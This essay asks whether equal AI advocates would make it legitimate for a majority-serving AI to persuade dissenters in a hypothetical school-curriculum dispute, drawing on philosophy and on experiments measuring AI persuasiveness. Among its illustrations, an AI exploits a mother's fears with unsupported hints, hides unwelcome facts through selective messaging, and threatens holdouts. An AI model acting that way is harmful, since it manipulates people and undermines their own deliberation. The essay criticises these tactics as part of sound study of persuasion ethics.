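# Equal access to AI advocates as a condition for legitimate persuasion of dissenters

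## Persuading dissenters with AI, and the case for giving them advocates of their own

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can argue for a view, respond to objections and adapt to the person they are addressing. A community could use such a system to carry out what most of its members want, and also to persuade dissenters to change their minds. One proposed safeguard is to give dissenters AI systems that argue their side equally well, much as courts give both parties counsel and broadcasters give both candidates airtime.

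Suppose a community of 1,000 people has to decide how to school its children. Nine hundred want a common curriculum, and the other hundred want schools of their own. The community runs a majority-serving AI, a system that takes its goals from what most members want. The AI starts talking to the hundred dissenters, who reject the majority's view. It has unlimited time and an answer to every objection. The conversations continue until all hundred agree, and the community then votes 1,000 to none for the common curriculum.

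Many people would hesitate to call this the same result as a unanimous vote among neighbours who had talked the matter over by themselves, even though nobody lost and, on paper, no vote could go better.

### What the agreement is worth

The hundred's agreement may be worth quite a lot. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper on persuasive AI, the philosopher Robin McKenna imagines a chatbot that offers good arguments for lowering taxes on the very rich. A user considers them and becomes less sure that those taxes should go up. McKenna finds it hard to see anything irrational in that, because the user has responded to new evidence. The hundred may be in the same position, since perhaps none of them had ever seen a budget for a small school. The fact that software did the arguing can't by itself be what is wrong with their agreement.

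One reason for doubt comes from political philosophy. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Bernard Williams (2005) takes it as an axiom that power does not justify itself. He derives from this what he calls the critical theory principle, that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power in question produced that acceptance. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, illustrates the principle with a state that indoctrinates its subjects through its own media or compulsory schooling. The justification is then circular, because the rulers point to consent that their own power produced. Aytac also quotes an earlier book by Williams, which says that someone who learns that another's power is the only reason they accept a moral claim has no reason left to go on accepting it.

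The principle must be extended somewhat to cover the school case, since the AI has not coerced anyone. But the common curriculum will bind the hundred once the community adopts it, and the side that will impose it also produced their consent. Williams concedes that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power in the relevant sense. Aytac goes further and argues that the principle discounts too much. Citizens may accept their state because its power over other people has become part of their own identity. Power has then shaped their acceptance, although nobody has dominated them. If Aytac is right, we have to examine how the majority's system caused the agreement, not just show that it did.

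A second reason concerns evidence. If an argument still convinces someone after careful thought, that is ordinarily some evidence that the argument is good. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) argues that highly persuasive AI weakens this evidence if the AI is not also reliably truthful. In this effect, which philosophers call undercutting defeat, a person loses the reason to trust what led them to a conclusion but gains no reason to think the conclusion false. One of the hundred might reflect that the system would have sounded just as convincing if the 900 had wanted the opposite.

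An AI could also mislead the hundred by leaving things out. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, describes a candidate who makes only honest, well-evidenced arguments but uses online targeting to show each voter only the ones likely to persuade that voter. Mitchell thinks this misleads people. Listeners normally assume that a speaker has been as informative as the occasion requires (one of the conversational norms that the philosopher Paul Grice described), so the voters mistake a selected part of the candidate's case for the whole. The candidate cannot excuse the omissions by a need for brevity, because the campaign sends each voter as many messages as it would have sent without targeting. An AI that speaks to each dissenter in private can do the same thing. It could discuss costs with a parent who worries about costs, and never mention to a parent who cares about religion that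 the common timetable drops religious instruction.

Even complete and honest argument can press too hard. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses the philosopher George Tsai's case of a father who bombards his daughter with reasons to choose law school over graduate study in philosophy. The reasons may be good, but Tsai argues that the father's giving them exerts a pressure separate from that of the reasons themselves, and that this crowds out the daughter's own deliberation. A system that keeps talking until people agree seems clearly open to the same objection, although it has no parental authority. The 900 also have a practical interest in avoiding such pressure. As McKenna notes, a change of mind that rests on the right reasons is more robust and less likely to give way when new evidence turns up. If the consent of the hundred rests on something else,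 any of them could withdraw it on first meeting a good counterargument.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and legitimacy

These doubts mix up several kinds of influence, and the argument for equal advocates depends on distinguishing them. McKenna uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion in general as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where the person has "some measure of freedom". If the AI talks to a mother for a week and she still wants a separate school, it has only attempted persuasion.

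Rational persuasion is changing someone's attitude only by giving reasons that the person recognises as reasons. McKenna quotes a more exact account by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. On their account, A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude when four conditions hold:

1. A causes B to adopt the attitude.
2. A uses no means of doing so except giving B reasons for it.
3. B adopts it because B recognises at least some of those reasons.
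4. A intends all of this.

Suppose the AI shows a father that a school for the hundred's children could not afford a science laboratory. If he looks at the figures, finds them right, and accepts the common curriculum because of them, he has been rationally persuaded. If the conversation only prompts him to read further, and he changes his mind because of something else he finds, the third condition fails. It also fails if he agrees because the conclusion suits his politics and the figures played no part. McKenna warns that the presence of arguments in a message does not show that the arguments were what persuaded someone.

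The fourth condition raises a puzzle because many philosophers doubt that AI systems have intentions. McKenna avoids it by treating the system as a technology of persuasion and whoever deploys it as the persuader. So in the school case, the persuaders are the 900, or the officials who run the system for them.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. For example, the AI might have learned from earlier chats that one mother dreads her son being lonely. Every evening, it could hint that children at small schools end up without friends, timing the hints for when she is tired and having no evidence for the claim. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines AI outputs as manipulative when they are likely to change beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive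 biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. This definition fits the example and requires no claim about what the system intends.

Writers use "persuasion" in different senses, which can confuse a reader who moves between philosophy and the experimental literature. McKenna contrasts persuasion with manipulation, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion. So do the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2024) in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, partly for the practical reason that a person or system told to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational and manipulative means, so an experiment that measures "persuasion" usually measures both.

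The distinction is also hard to apply in particular cases. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a fitness coach who cites sound health research and shames the client's body in the same session. Jones and Bergen point to the selective use of true facts, and McKenna makes a similar point about a historian who claims to present the facts without spin but picks only the flattering ones. Yet an appeal to the listener's values need not be manipulative. McKenna defends presenting climate change to conservatives as an opening for business innovation, arguing that this framing lets them weigh evidence they would otherwise have dismissed. By that standard, the AI may tell a parent who values local tradition that the common curriculum includes local history, if that is true.

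Coercion is influence by force or threat, which leaves the person no real choice. El-Sayed and colleagues speak of "irresistible incentives". The AI coerces the hundred if it tells them that families who hold out will lose their children's school places. The threat gives the parents a reason to say yes, but no reason to think the common curriculum is any better. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes and criticises an older scheme in bioethics that puts rational persuasion at one end and coercion at the other, and calls everything in between manipulation. That middle category is very wide and includes most of the disputed cases in the school example.

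Legitimacy is a different kind of term because it describes the standing of a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010) treats political legitimacy as a virtue of institutions and of the decisions people make within them, and distinguishes a descriptive sense from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, a decision is legitimate if people believe it is rightful. The 1,000 to none vote would meet that standard however the AI got its results. Legitimacy in the normative sense depends on whether the belief is warranted, which a poll can't settle. In the school case, persuasion is legitimate if the agreement it produces can properly help justify the common curriculum to the hundred who must live under it.

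Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision legitimate in this normative sense. According to the encyclopedia's entry *Political Legitimacy*, some look mainly at how the decision was made, while others hold that the values it realises matter as well or instead. The first group will ask how the hundred came to agree, and the second will also ask whether the common curriculum treats their children decently.

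### The argument from equal advocacy

The proposed safeguard is to give the hundred an AI advocate, an AI system that finds, makes and answers arguments on behalf of one side. This is a procedural safeguard because it changes the conditions of the conversation without taking a position on the schools question. The argument for it has the following premises.

- Premise 1: One-sided AI persuasion is objectionable because dissenters face persuasive power that they cannot answer.
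- Premise 2: Equally capable advocates remove that inequality.
- Premise 3: Persuasion free of that inequality is acceptable.
- Premise 4: A community can provide such equality and keep it up.
- Conclusion: With equal advocates, AI persuasion of dissenters is legitimate.

This argument reconstructs what someone who proposes the safeguard seems committed to, and none of the philosophers above puts it forward in this form. The claim that persuasion with equal advocates would be legitimate depends only on Premises 2 and 3, and it could be true even if nobody ever built such advocates. Premise 1 explains why the community needs a safeguard, and Premise 4 makes the claim something a community could act on.

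Premise 1 is partly empirical. Experiments can compare how far an AI system and an unaided person move people's opinions, and how well people hold their ground against each. The premise is also partly moral, because it says that facing power one cannot answer is objectionable. Theories of political equality are relevant to that claim, and so is a dispute about resistance. Many writers assume that permissible influence must be easy to resist, and the leading account measures ease by the effort that resisting takes. *Rational Persuasion, Effort and ‘Easy Resistibility’* argues that this account has difficulty with textbook cases of rational persuasion. A plain proof, for instance, is very hard to resist but wrongs nobody. A defender of Premise 1 therefore has to say what kind of unanswerable power is objectionable.

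Premise 2, that equal advocates remove the inequality, can be tested once "equal" is defined. Researchers can put two matched systems on opposite sides and measure how opinions change. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that AI content for both sides simply cancels out. *Toxic online environments are what makes rational persuasion* (2024), a reply to Mitchell and Douglas, raises another possibility. A person who hears good reasons for and against a diet, and cannot judge which are stronger, may side with whoever spoke first. If the hundred are like that, the result could still depend on which of two equally skilled advocates speaks first. Courts and broadcasters have long tried to equalise advocacy, and their record is another kind of evidence.

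No experiment could establish Premise 3, that persuasion free of the inequality is acceptable. The way to test it is to imagine two perfectly matched sides and look for remaining problems. For instance, both advocates might prey on the same mother's fear for her son. Premise 3 is a stronger claim than it looks, because Premise 1 states one objection to one-sided persuasion, and Premise 3 holds only if removing that objection leaves no other serious one. Norms of fair debate are relevant here, as are the complaints about selective messages and excessive pressure, which do not obviously depend on one side being stronger.

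The evidence on Premise 4 is institutional and technical. It includes what advocates would cost, who would build and control them (McKenna worries that a few companies could come to dominate the supply of arguments), and whether advocates that start out equal would still be equal after a year of upgrades. McKenna adds a political difficulty. People will dispute any conditions on the proper use of persuasive AI, and the 900 and the hundred may well disagree about whether their advocates are equal.

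### Necessary and sufficient conditions

"Dissenters should have equal advocates" can mean that equal advocates are necessary for legitimate persuasion, or that they are sufficient for it. A condition is necessary if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always occurs with it. In many assemblies, a quorum is necessary for a valid vote but not sufficient, because someone can still miscount the ballots.

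If equal advocacy is necessary, the 900 cannot rely on their unanimous vote unless the hundred had advocates as good as the majority's. If it is sufficient, the 900 may rely on any agreement that results once the hundred have such advocates. The argument from equal advocacy concludes that it is sufficient. Premise 1 gives some support to the claim that it is necessary but doesn't establish it, since other remedies might also meet the objection. For example, the community could switch the system off and have neighbours talk to the hundred instead, or require the one system to present both cases to everybody.

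A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone who thinks that two equally dishonest advocates would still spoil the vote denies that equal advocates are sufficient, but can still believe they are necessary. If nobody can provide equal advocates, the sufficiency claim never applies, but the necessity claim implies that the 900 may not use their system to persuade the hundred at all.

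## What "equal" could mean: tools, skill, reach or influence

According to Premise 2, equally capable advocates would remove the inequality between the 900 and the hundred. But "equal" could refer to the tools each side has, how well its advocate argues, who hears it, or how many minds it changes. Sides that are equal in one respect can easily be unequal in another, so a community could provide one kind of equality, say truthfully that it had treated both sides equally, and still leave the dissenters badly outmatched.

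### Four kinds of equality

Equal access means that both sides may use the same advocates on the same terms. Suppose the community buys one AI system and lets any resident have it argue for either position for free. The 900 and the hundred then have equal access. But suppose the system was trained on thousands of reports on common curricula and almost nothing on very small schools, so it argues fluently for the common curriculum and offers only generalities for the alternative. The community then lacks equal capability, which would require each side's advocate to argue its assigned position equally well.

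Suppose engineers fix this, and experienced debaters can no longer find any difference in quality between the two advocates. The majority's advocate calls on each of the hundred parents every evening, while the dissenters' advocate is on a web page that parents have to find for themselves, and six do. Equal reach requires that the same people hear both advocates for the same amount of time, so these advocates don't have equal reach even though they are equally good.

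Suppose each advocate now gets an hour with every one of the 1,000 residents. Afterwards, 30 of the 100 dissenters have switched to the common curriculum, and 9 of the other 900 residents have switched away from it. The advocates had equal reach but unequal influence. Equal influence means that both sides change minds at the same rate, so the dissenters' advocate would have had to win over 270 people to match the majority's 30 percent. If both sides kept changing minds at that rate, the two camps would move towards the same size. The figures don't show why the dissenters' advocate fell short. The common curriculum may be the better idea, or it may be the more familiar one.

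*Equal Opportunity and Good Democratic Outcomes* (Méndez, 2014) also separates influence from time to speak. Méndez defines influence as persuading someone to vote in a way that person otherwise would not have. Giving a father new reasons for the vote he already meant to cast does not count. Méndez concludes that nobody can measure influence directly, because nobody can observe how the father would have voted if left alone. The community could estimate an average effect by comparing residents who had heard an advocate with residents who had not, but counting hours of speaking time will always be easier.

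### Dividing 1,000 hours

Equal reach, measured in hours, treats each side equally, but a community might reasonably think it should treat individual people equally instead.

Say it has 1,000 hours of advocate time to hand out. Under per-head allocation, each resident controls one hour and gives it to his or her own side. Under per-view allocation, each position in the dispute gets the same number of hours. The last row of the table shows the case where the hundred turn out to be two groups of 50. One wants religious instruction, the other wants small classes, and neither cares much about the other's complaint.

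| Rule | Hours for the common curriculum | Hours for dissenting views | Time each majority member commands | Time each dissenter commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per head | 900 | 100 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Per view, two views | 500 | 500 | 33 minutes | 5 hours |
| Per view, three views | 333 | 333 + 333 | 22 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

If advocacy is allocated equally per person, a view with a nine-to-one lead in votes also gets nine times as much advocacy. Allocating it equally per view removes that lead, but each dissenter then gets nine times as much advocacy as a member of the majority. When the dissenters split into two equal groups, that ratio rises to 18 to one, and the common curriculum's share of the time falls from half to a third even though it has kept all its supporters.

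This gives everyone a reason to split their position into several. The 900 could say that some of them want a common curriculum to save money and others want it so that children from different families mix. With four views, each gets 250 hours, and the two majority positions are back to 500 between them. With ten views, each gets 100 hours, so a single resident who wants to abolish schooling gets as much time as the entire hundred would have had under the per-head rule. Somebody has to decide what counts as a separate view, and both sides have an interest in the answer. The 900 will be inclined to count only "for" and "against", while the hundred will draw finer distinctions.

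Christiano (1990), in *Political Equality*, finds a similar difficulty in voting. He adapts an example of Brian Barry's in which five people share a train compartment. Four want to ban smoking, and three want to ban the radio. If they vote on the questions separately, they ban both. But three of them would prefer allowing both to banning both, because two care more about hearing the radio than about avoiding smoke, and the third cares more about smoking than about quiet. Everyone has an equal vote either way, but the result still depends on how someone divided up the questions. Christiano thinks a fully egalitarian procedure would have to settle every issue as one package, which no real community can do.

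His analysis also helps us choose between the two ways of dividing the hours. A voting rule is anonymous if it doesn't matter who cast which vote, and neutral if no option needs fewer votes than another to win. Both allocations are neutral in this sense. Per-view allocation gives each school plan 500 hours, and per-head allocation would give separate schools the 900 hours if 900 people wanted them. Christiano also values neutrality only for its effect on people, because a rule that favours an option puts the people who oppose that option at a disadvantage. So the 900 have a reasonable complaint about a rule that gives each of their opponents nine times as much advocacy as each of them gets.

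I think a better defence of per-view allocation starts from the listener. A mother choosing between the two plans needs to hear a good case for each. The time it takes to explain a plan has little to do with how many of her neighbours support it.

### What political theorists would equalise

Christiano's principle is that people should have equal shares of all the relevant means of getting what they want from a collective decision. This suggests that each resident should get the same AI advocate for the same amount of time.

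Other theorists focus on opportunities. In *Political Quality*, Estlund collects several of their formulations to criticise them. Harry Brighouse advocates "equal availability of political influence", which requires shielding politics from differences in income and wealth. Jack Knight and James Johnson want "equal opportunity of access to political influence", including equality in the resources that participants may use in deliberation.

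Brighouse does not object if people leave their opportunities unused. In a passage quoted in Wodak's *What Is the Point of Political Equality?* (2024), he asks why it should matter that Julian, who loves public life, has more influence than Sandy, who would rather work on his psychic powers. By the same reasoning, if 40 of the hundred never open their advocate, they have no complaint as long as they could have.

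Wodak is more concerned about this. From 1962 to 1983, Australia gave First Nations citizens the right to vote in federal elections but exempted them from the duty to enrol, which applied to everyone else. Overall turnout was about 95 percent, and many accounts put First Nations turnout well below that. Wodak argues that the exemption made First Nations citizens less politically equal because it reduced their actual influence, even though it took away none of their opportunities. A community could do something similar by switching on the majority's advocate for every household and asking dissenters to register for theirs. Wodak concludes that political equality is equality of influence, a view that almost everyone else in the debate dismisses. Even so, Wodak doesn't want the state to cancel out every advantage that passionate or persuasive people have outside the polling booth.

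One compromise is the standard in *Political Equality, Epistocracy, and Expensive Tastes*, which describes the purest democracy as one in which citizens of the same aptitude and motivation have equal influence, whatever their wealth. AI advocates make that standard hard to apply, because a wealthy faction can now buy the ability to argue.

The same concern with ability divides the theorists who want equal opportunity. Peter, in *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*, reads Knight and Johnson as asking that people have equal resources and also be able to use them effectively. On this reading, a parent who can't explain her objection to the advocate has less than equal standing even if she has the same log-in as everyone else. Peter argues that equalising only all-purpose resources will leave some people unable to take part as equals, but that to equalise effective ability, a community has to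 settle contested value judgments beforehand, which removes them from the debate.

To certify that two AI advocates argue equally well, an examiner needs a view of what a good argument for separate schools would be. An examiner who thinks religion has no place in school policy will give low marks to an advocate that appeals to it.

Deliberative democrats, who think that public reasoning is central to democracy, hold instead that each speaker's influence should match the strength of the reasons that speaker gives. *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* (Pottle, 2024) describes this standard, under which wealth and prejudice should make no difference. By this standard, the 30 conversions against 9 might be exactly right. Estlund points out that if equal influence were all that mattered, a coin toss would provide it. He remarks that no democratic theorist he knows of regrets the extra influence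 that people get by offering good reasons.

### Could equality make the debate worse?

Estlund then argues that even equal availability of influence is the wrong goal. He first distinguishes input, the absolute amount that someone contributes to politics, from influence, that person's share of the total. For simplicity, he measures input in money. Everyone's input can grow at once, as it would if all citizens wrote more letters to their representatives, but one person's influence can grow only if somebody else's shrinks.

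Estlund then assumes that a community decides better when a given amount of input is spread more equally, and when there is more input at a given level of inequality. Equality helps partly because powerful people tend to slant decisions in their own favour. These two aims can conflict. He compares a debate in which one side speaks for 60 minutes and the other for 50 with one in which each side gets two minutes. The second is perfectly equal, but an onlooker would probably learn much less from it. If equality can be achieved only by reducing everybody's input to a very low level, the community may make worse decisions.

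Estlund limits the inequalities this allows. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a departure from strict equality can improve decisions only if everyone gains input. He calls this the Epistemic Difference Principle, after John Rawls's principle that economic inequalities must benefit the worst off. He also rules out giving anyone more influence for being wiser, since reasonable citizens could reject any ranking of who is wiser.

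Estlund illustrates the possibility with a city of 200,000 voters, where the highest equal contribution is $5 each, or $1 million in total. The city then sells vouchers, each worth $50 to a campaign. The first costs $50 and each further one costs 75 percent more than the last, so five cost $1,027.55. If 5 percent of voters buy between one and five vouchers, the surcharges pay for a free voucher of about $14 for everyone else. The smallest contribution rises from $5 to $19, the largest is $255, and the total passes $5.1 million. Estlund admits he can't tell whether the extra input outweighs the inequality in this case.

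His argument works best in the schools case when equality is possible only at a very low level. Suppose either both advocates get 20 hours, or one gets 600 and the other 500. It is hard to see what the hundred would gain by insisting on 20. *Having Enough of a Say* raises a related objection about voting, that strict equality is satisfied just as well when nobody has a vote as when everybody has one.

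In *An epistemic argument for an egalitarian public sphere*, Bennett (2020) agrees that the quality of decisions matters, but denies that more speech always improves it. People have limited attention for politics, so if campaign spending doubles from one billion dollars to two, voters are very unlikely to spend twice as long thinking about the election. Much of the extra money raises the price of their attention, and richer speakers drown out poorer ones.

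Bennett cares about the range of arguments each person takes in. He imagines one voter who hears only from sources that favour the Blue party, and another who hears about the strengths and weaknesses of both Blue and Red. The second voter is more likely to choose well, even if the first has spent twice as long on the subject, learned more true facts and been told no lies.

In Estlund's voucher city, an ordinary voter's input nearly quadruples, from $5 to $19, but their share of all input falls by about a quarter. If campaigns are competing for a fixed amount of attention, the share matters more than the dollars, so the ordinary voter is worse off.

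Bennett's reply doesn't justify the two-minute debate, because the audience could have taken in much more. So the disagreement depends largely on what is scarce. Another hour of an AI advocate's time may well be cheap. If so, the community can afford to give each side an equal and generous amount, and Estlund's objection is much weaker. But a parent's free evenings are still scarce. If the majority's advocate fills them, the dissenters' advocate can't catch up by producing more text.

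Bennett offers less guidance on how to divide the time. His proposal is compatible with giving all credible candidates the same public funds, and also with giving more to candidates who have more support. He also concedes that diversity has limits, since people would gain little from studying every abandoned pseudoscience. Someone would therefore have to judge which views are credible.

### When the familiar side has an easier job

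Pottle's article in the *American Political Science Review* mainly criticizes the deliberative standard. People come to a debate with inherited concepts, and they are more easily persuaded by claims that fit those concepts. Pottle's example is criminal justice in the United States. Researchers attribute falling support for the death penalty to the argument that courts will sometimes execute innocent people. People can accept that argument and still assume that punishment should be retribution. Someone who argues for rehabilitation has to overcome that assumption first, and prisoners, who have reason to challenge it, have had little part in the mainstream debate.

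Pottle describes this as a hermeneutic injustice, a gap in a community's shared concepts that makes it hard for an excluded group to be understood. Fair rules of discussion won't repair it, because the damage was done before the discussion began. Pottle objects only to slants in a community's concepts that come from shutting people out, since all concepts pick out some things and neglect others.

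Suppose residents have always called the common curriculum "the standard" and everything else "opting out". The dissenters' advocate can accept those words and present its side as an exception, or it can use part of its hour to replace them. The majority's advocate doesn't face this choice, so its job is easier even if both advocates have equal skill and time. Whether this wrongs the hundred depends on whether they had a fair part in shaping how the community talks about schools. If they didn't, the 30 conversions against 9 are poor evidence about which side had the better reasons.

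### What Premise 2 needs

According to Premise 1, persuasive power is objectionable when dissenters cannot answer it, so Premise 2 needs a kind of equality that lets them answer. Equal access is not enough, because the shared system may argue their side badly. Equal capability, the kind Premise 2 mentions, is not enough either, because an excellent advocate on a web page that only six of 100 parents have found does nothing for the other 94.

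Equal influence is too strong a requirement, because the community could guarantee it only by holding back whichever advocate had the better reasons. If a dissenter hears a capable reply for her side and still changes her mind, she has not faced a power that nobody could answer.

Premise 2 therefore requires equal capability and equal reach, with enough time for both sides to make their case. This favours per-view allocation. Small departures might be acceptable, much as courts require only that neither party suffer a substantial disadvantage. Estlund's 60 minutes against 50 would probably do little harm, but nine hours against one would be harmful. The community could meet this condition even if both advocates spoke only to the hundred dissenters and the other 900 people never heard the dissenting case.

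It would still need a list of views. If the 900 write that list and count the dissenters as one side, a mother who wants religious instruction for her son may be assigned an advocate who talks mostly about class sizes.

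## How large an advantage a persuading AI has over unaided people

Premise 1 is that dissenters face persuasive power they cannot answer. It would be false if an AI could persuade the hundred parents no better than a talkative neighbour could, and the parents would then hardly need advocates of their own.

### Champions against a chatbot

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The partner was either a person or an AI, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

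The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was ordinary online workers, and the second was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The third was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

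| Persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group | Additional shift when an AI argued instead |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI moved people about 13 points, almost three times as far as a lay person did and about one and a half times as far as an elite debater. No individual lay person, tournament winner or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

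The gap was also wide among people who initially opposed the position. After talking to the AI, 48 percent of them supported it, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. If the hundred parents reacted the same way, one short conversation each with the AI would win 48 of them over to the common curriculum, compared with 24 to 34 for a human persuader. That assumption is doubtful, because parents probably care more about their own children's school than survey participants care about a policy someone has picked for them.

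### Why the AI did better

The researchers then tried to narrow the gap by inviting 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19 percent longer and their conversations contained 54 percent more checkable claims, but they were only 1 point more persuasive, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Compared with the AI in the same study, they were 6.0 points less persuasive before coaching and 4.1 points less persuasive after it.

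Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. It had been writing 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

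The data don't show why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person. Either would be compatible with rational persuasion if the claims are true. But people might also treat a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing what is on it. A father who accepts the common curriculum because the list is long has not responded to the reasons on it.

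The explanation gives "cannot answer" a fairly literal meaning. A parent who types at a debater's speed can't check and rebut 37 claims in 15 minutes. The explanation also suggests that the community could limit the length and speed of the AI's messages instead of providing advocates. It would have to limit the number of conversations too, because even a slow AI can talk to all hundred parents at once.

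### Training a model to persuade

Earlier experiments pointed to the same mechanism. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points against 8.3).

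Post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial training on text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. In the most successful method, the researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. The chatbot then produced at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Giving the models information about the listener added less than 1 point, however the researchers supplied it. That information included things like age, party and a short statement of the person's views, which is much less than an assistant might learn from a year of private conversations.

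Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. A majority that tunes its AI only to convert dissenters could therefore make it less truthful without asking it to lie. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Models told to give only accurate information were far worse at promoting the theories. An accuracy rule might therefore remove some of the AI's advantage, at least when its side has a weak case.

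Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least. Instructing the models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so. In the first experiment, this instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13.

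The study also found that conversations with AI changed opinions more than real campaign videos did. Conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, conversations shifted opinion by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for a video in an earlier study. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and could not reply to anyone, so part of this gap must come from the difference in format.

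### Opinions and actions

A community needs people to act, for example by voting or enrolling their children, and a change of opinion does not guarantee that they will. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. It also increased donations to the organisations behind the petitions.

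The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Arguing from information was one of the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while its effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported it.

This creates a second inequality in the school case. Even if the majority's AI converted none of the 100 dissenters, it could still get more of the 900 to vote. Dissenters without a comparable system would have to mobilise their supporters themselves.

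### How listeners defend themselves

These figures measure how far people moved, not whether they could have resisted, and some evidence suggests that many hardly try. In studies that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many of them thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

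If the hundred behave like this, one-sided persuasion will work partly because nobody argues their side. An advocate could do that for them, and a simple warning might also help them resist. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies in which a short warning before the conversation cut the AI's persuasive effect by about 46 percent. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that the AI was biased against their party cut the effect by 28 percent. The hundred would presumably be suspicious already, since they know whom the system serves.

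If those reductions carried over to the 13-point effect, a parent who had read the warning would move about 7 points and a suspicious one about 9, roughly what the canvassers and debaters achieved. The calculation is crude because the studies used different models and questions, but it suggests that an AI would be roughly as persuasive as a very good human persuader to dissenters who know what they are dealing with.

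### Forced and chosen exposure

The experiments above share a weakness as evidence about ordinary life. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under enforced exposure, meaning the researcher decides that participants will hear the AI's case. Participants can usually stop early, but they have signed up for the study and are being paid. When people choose their own exposure, they can ignore the AI altogether.

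*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared covert and open AI persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

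The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the first effect corresponds to 1 percentage point and the second to 21.

Kalla infers that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Open persuasion is powerful, but users don't have to sit through it. Covert persuasion, which is harder to avoid, had very little effect in this experiment. A covert chatbot has to wait for its subject to come up and may fit in only a few sentences before the user returns to another task, so the result does not show that secrecy itself made the arguments weak.

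Campaigns have already had trouble getting people to respond. A growing number used AI systems to text voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026, CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7 percent of the targeted voters responded, and only 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that rate, about two of the hundred parents would answer the majority's first message.

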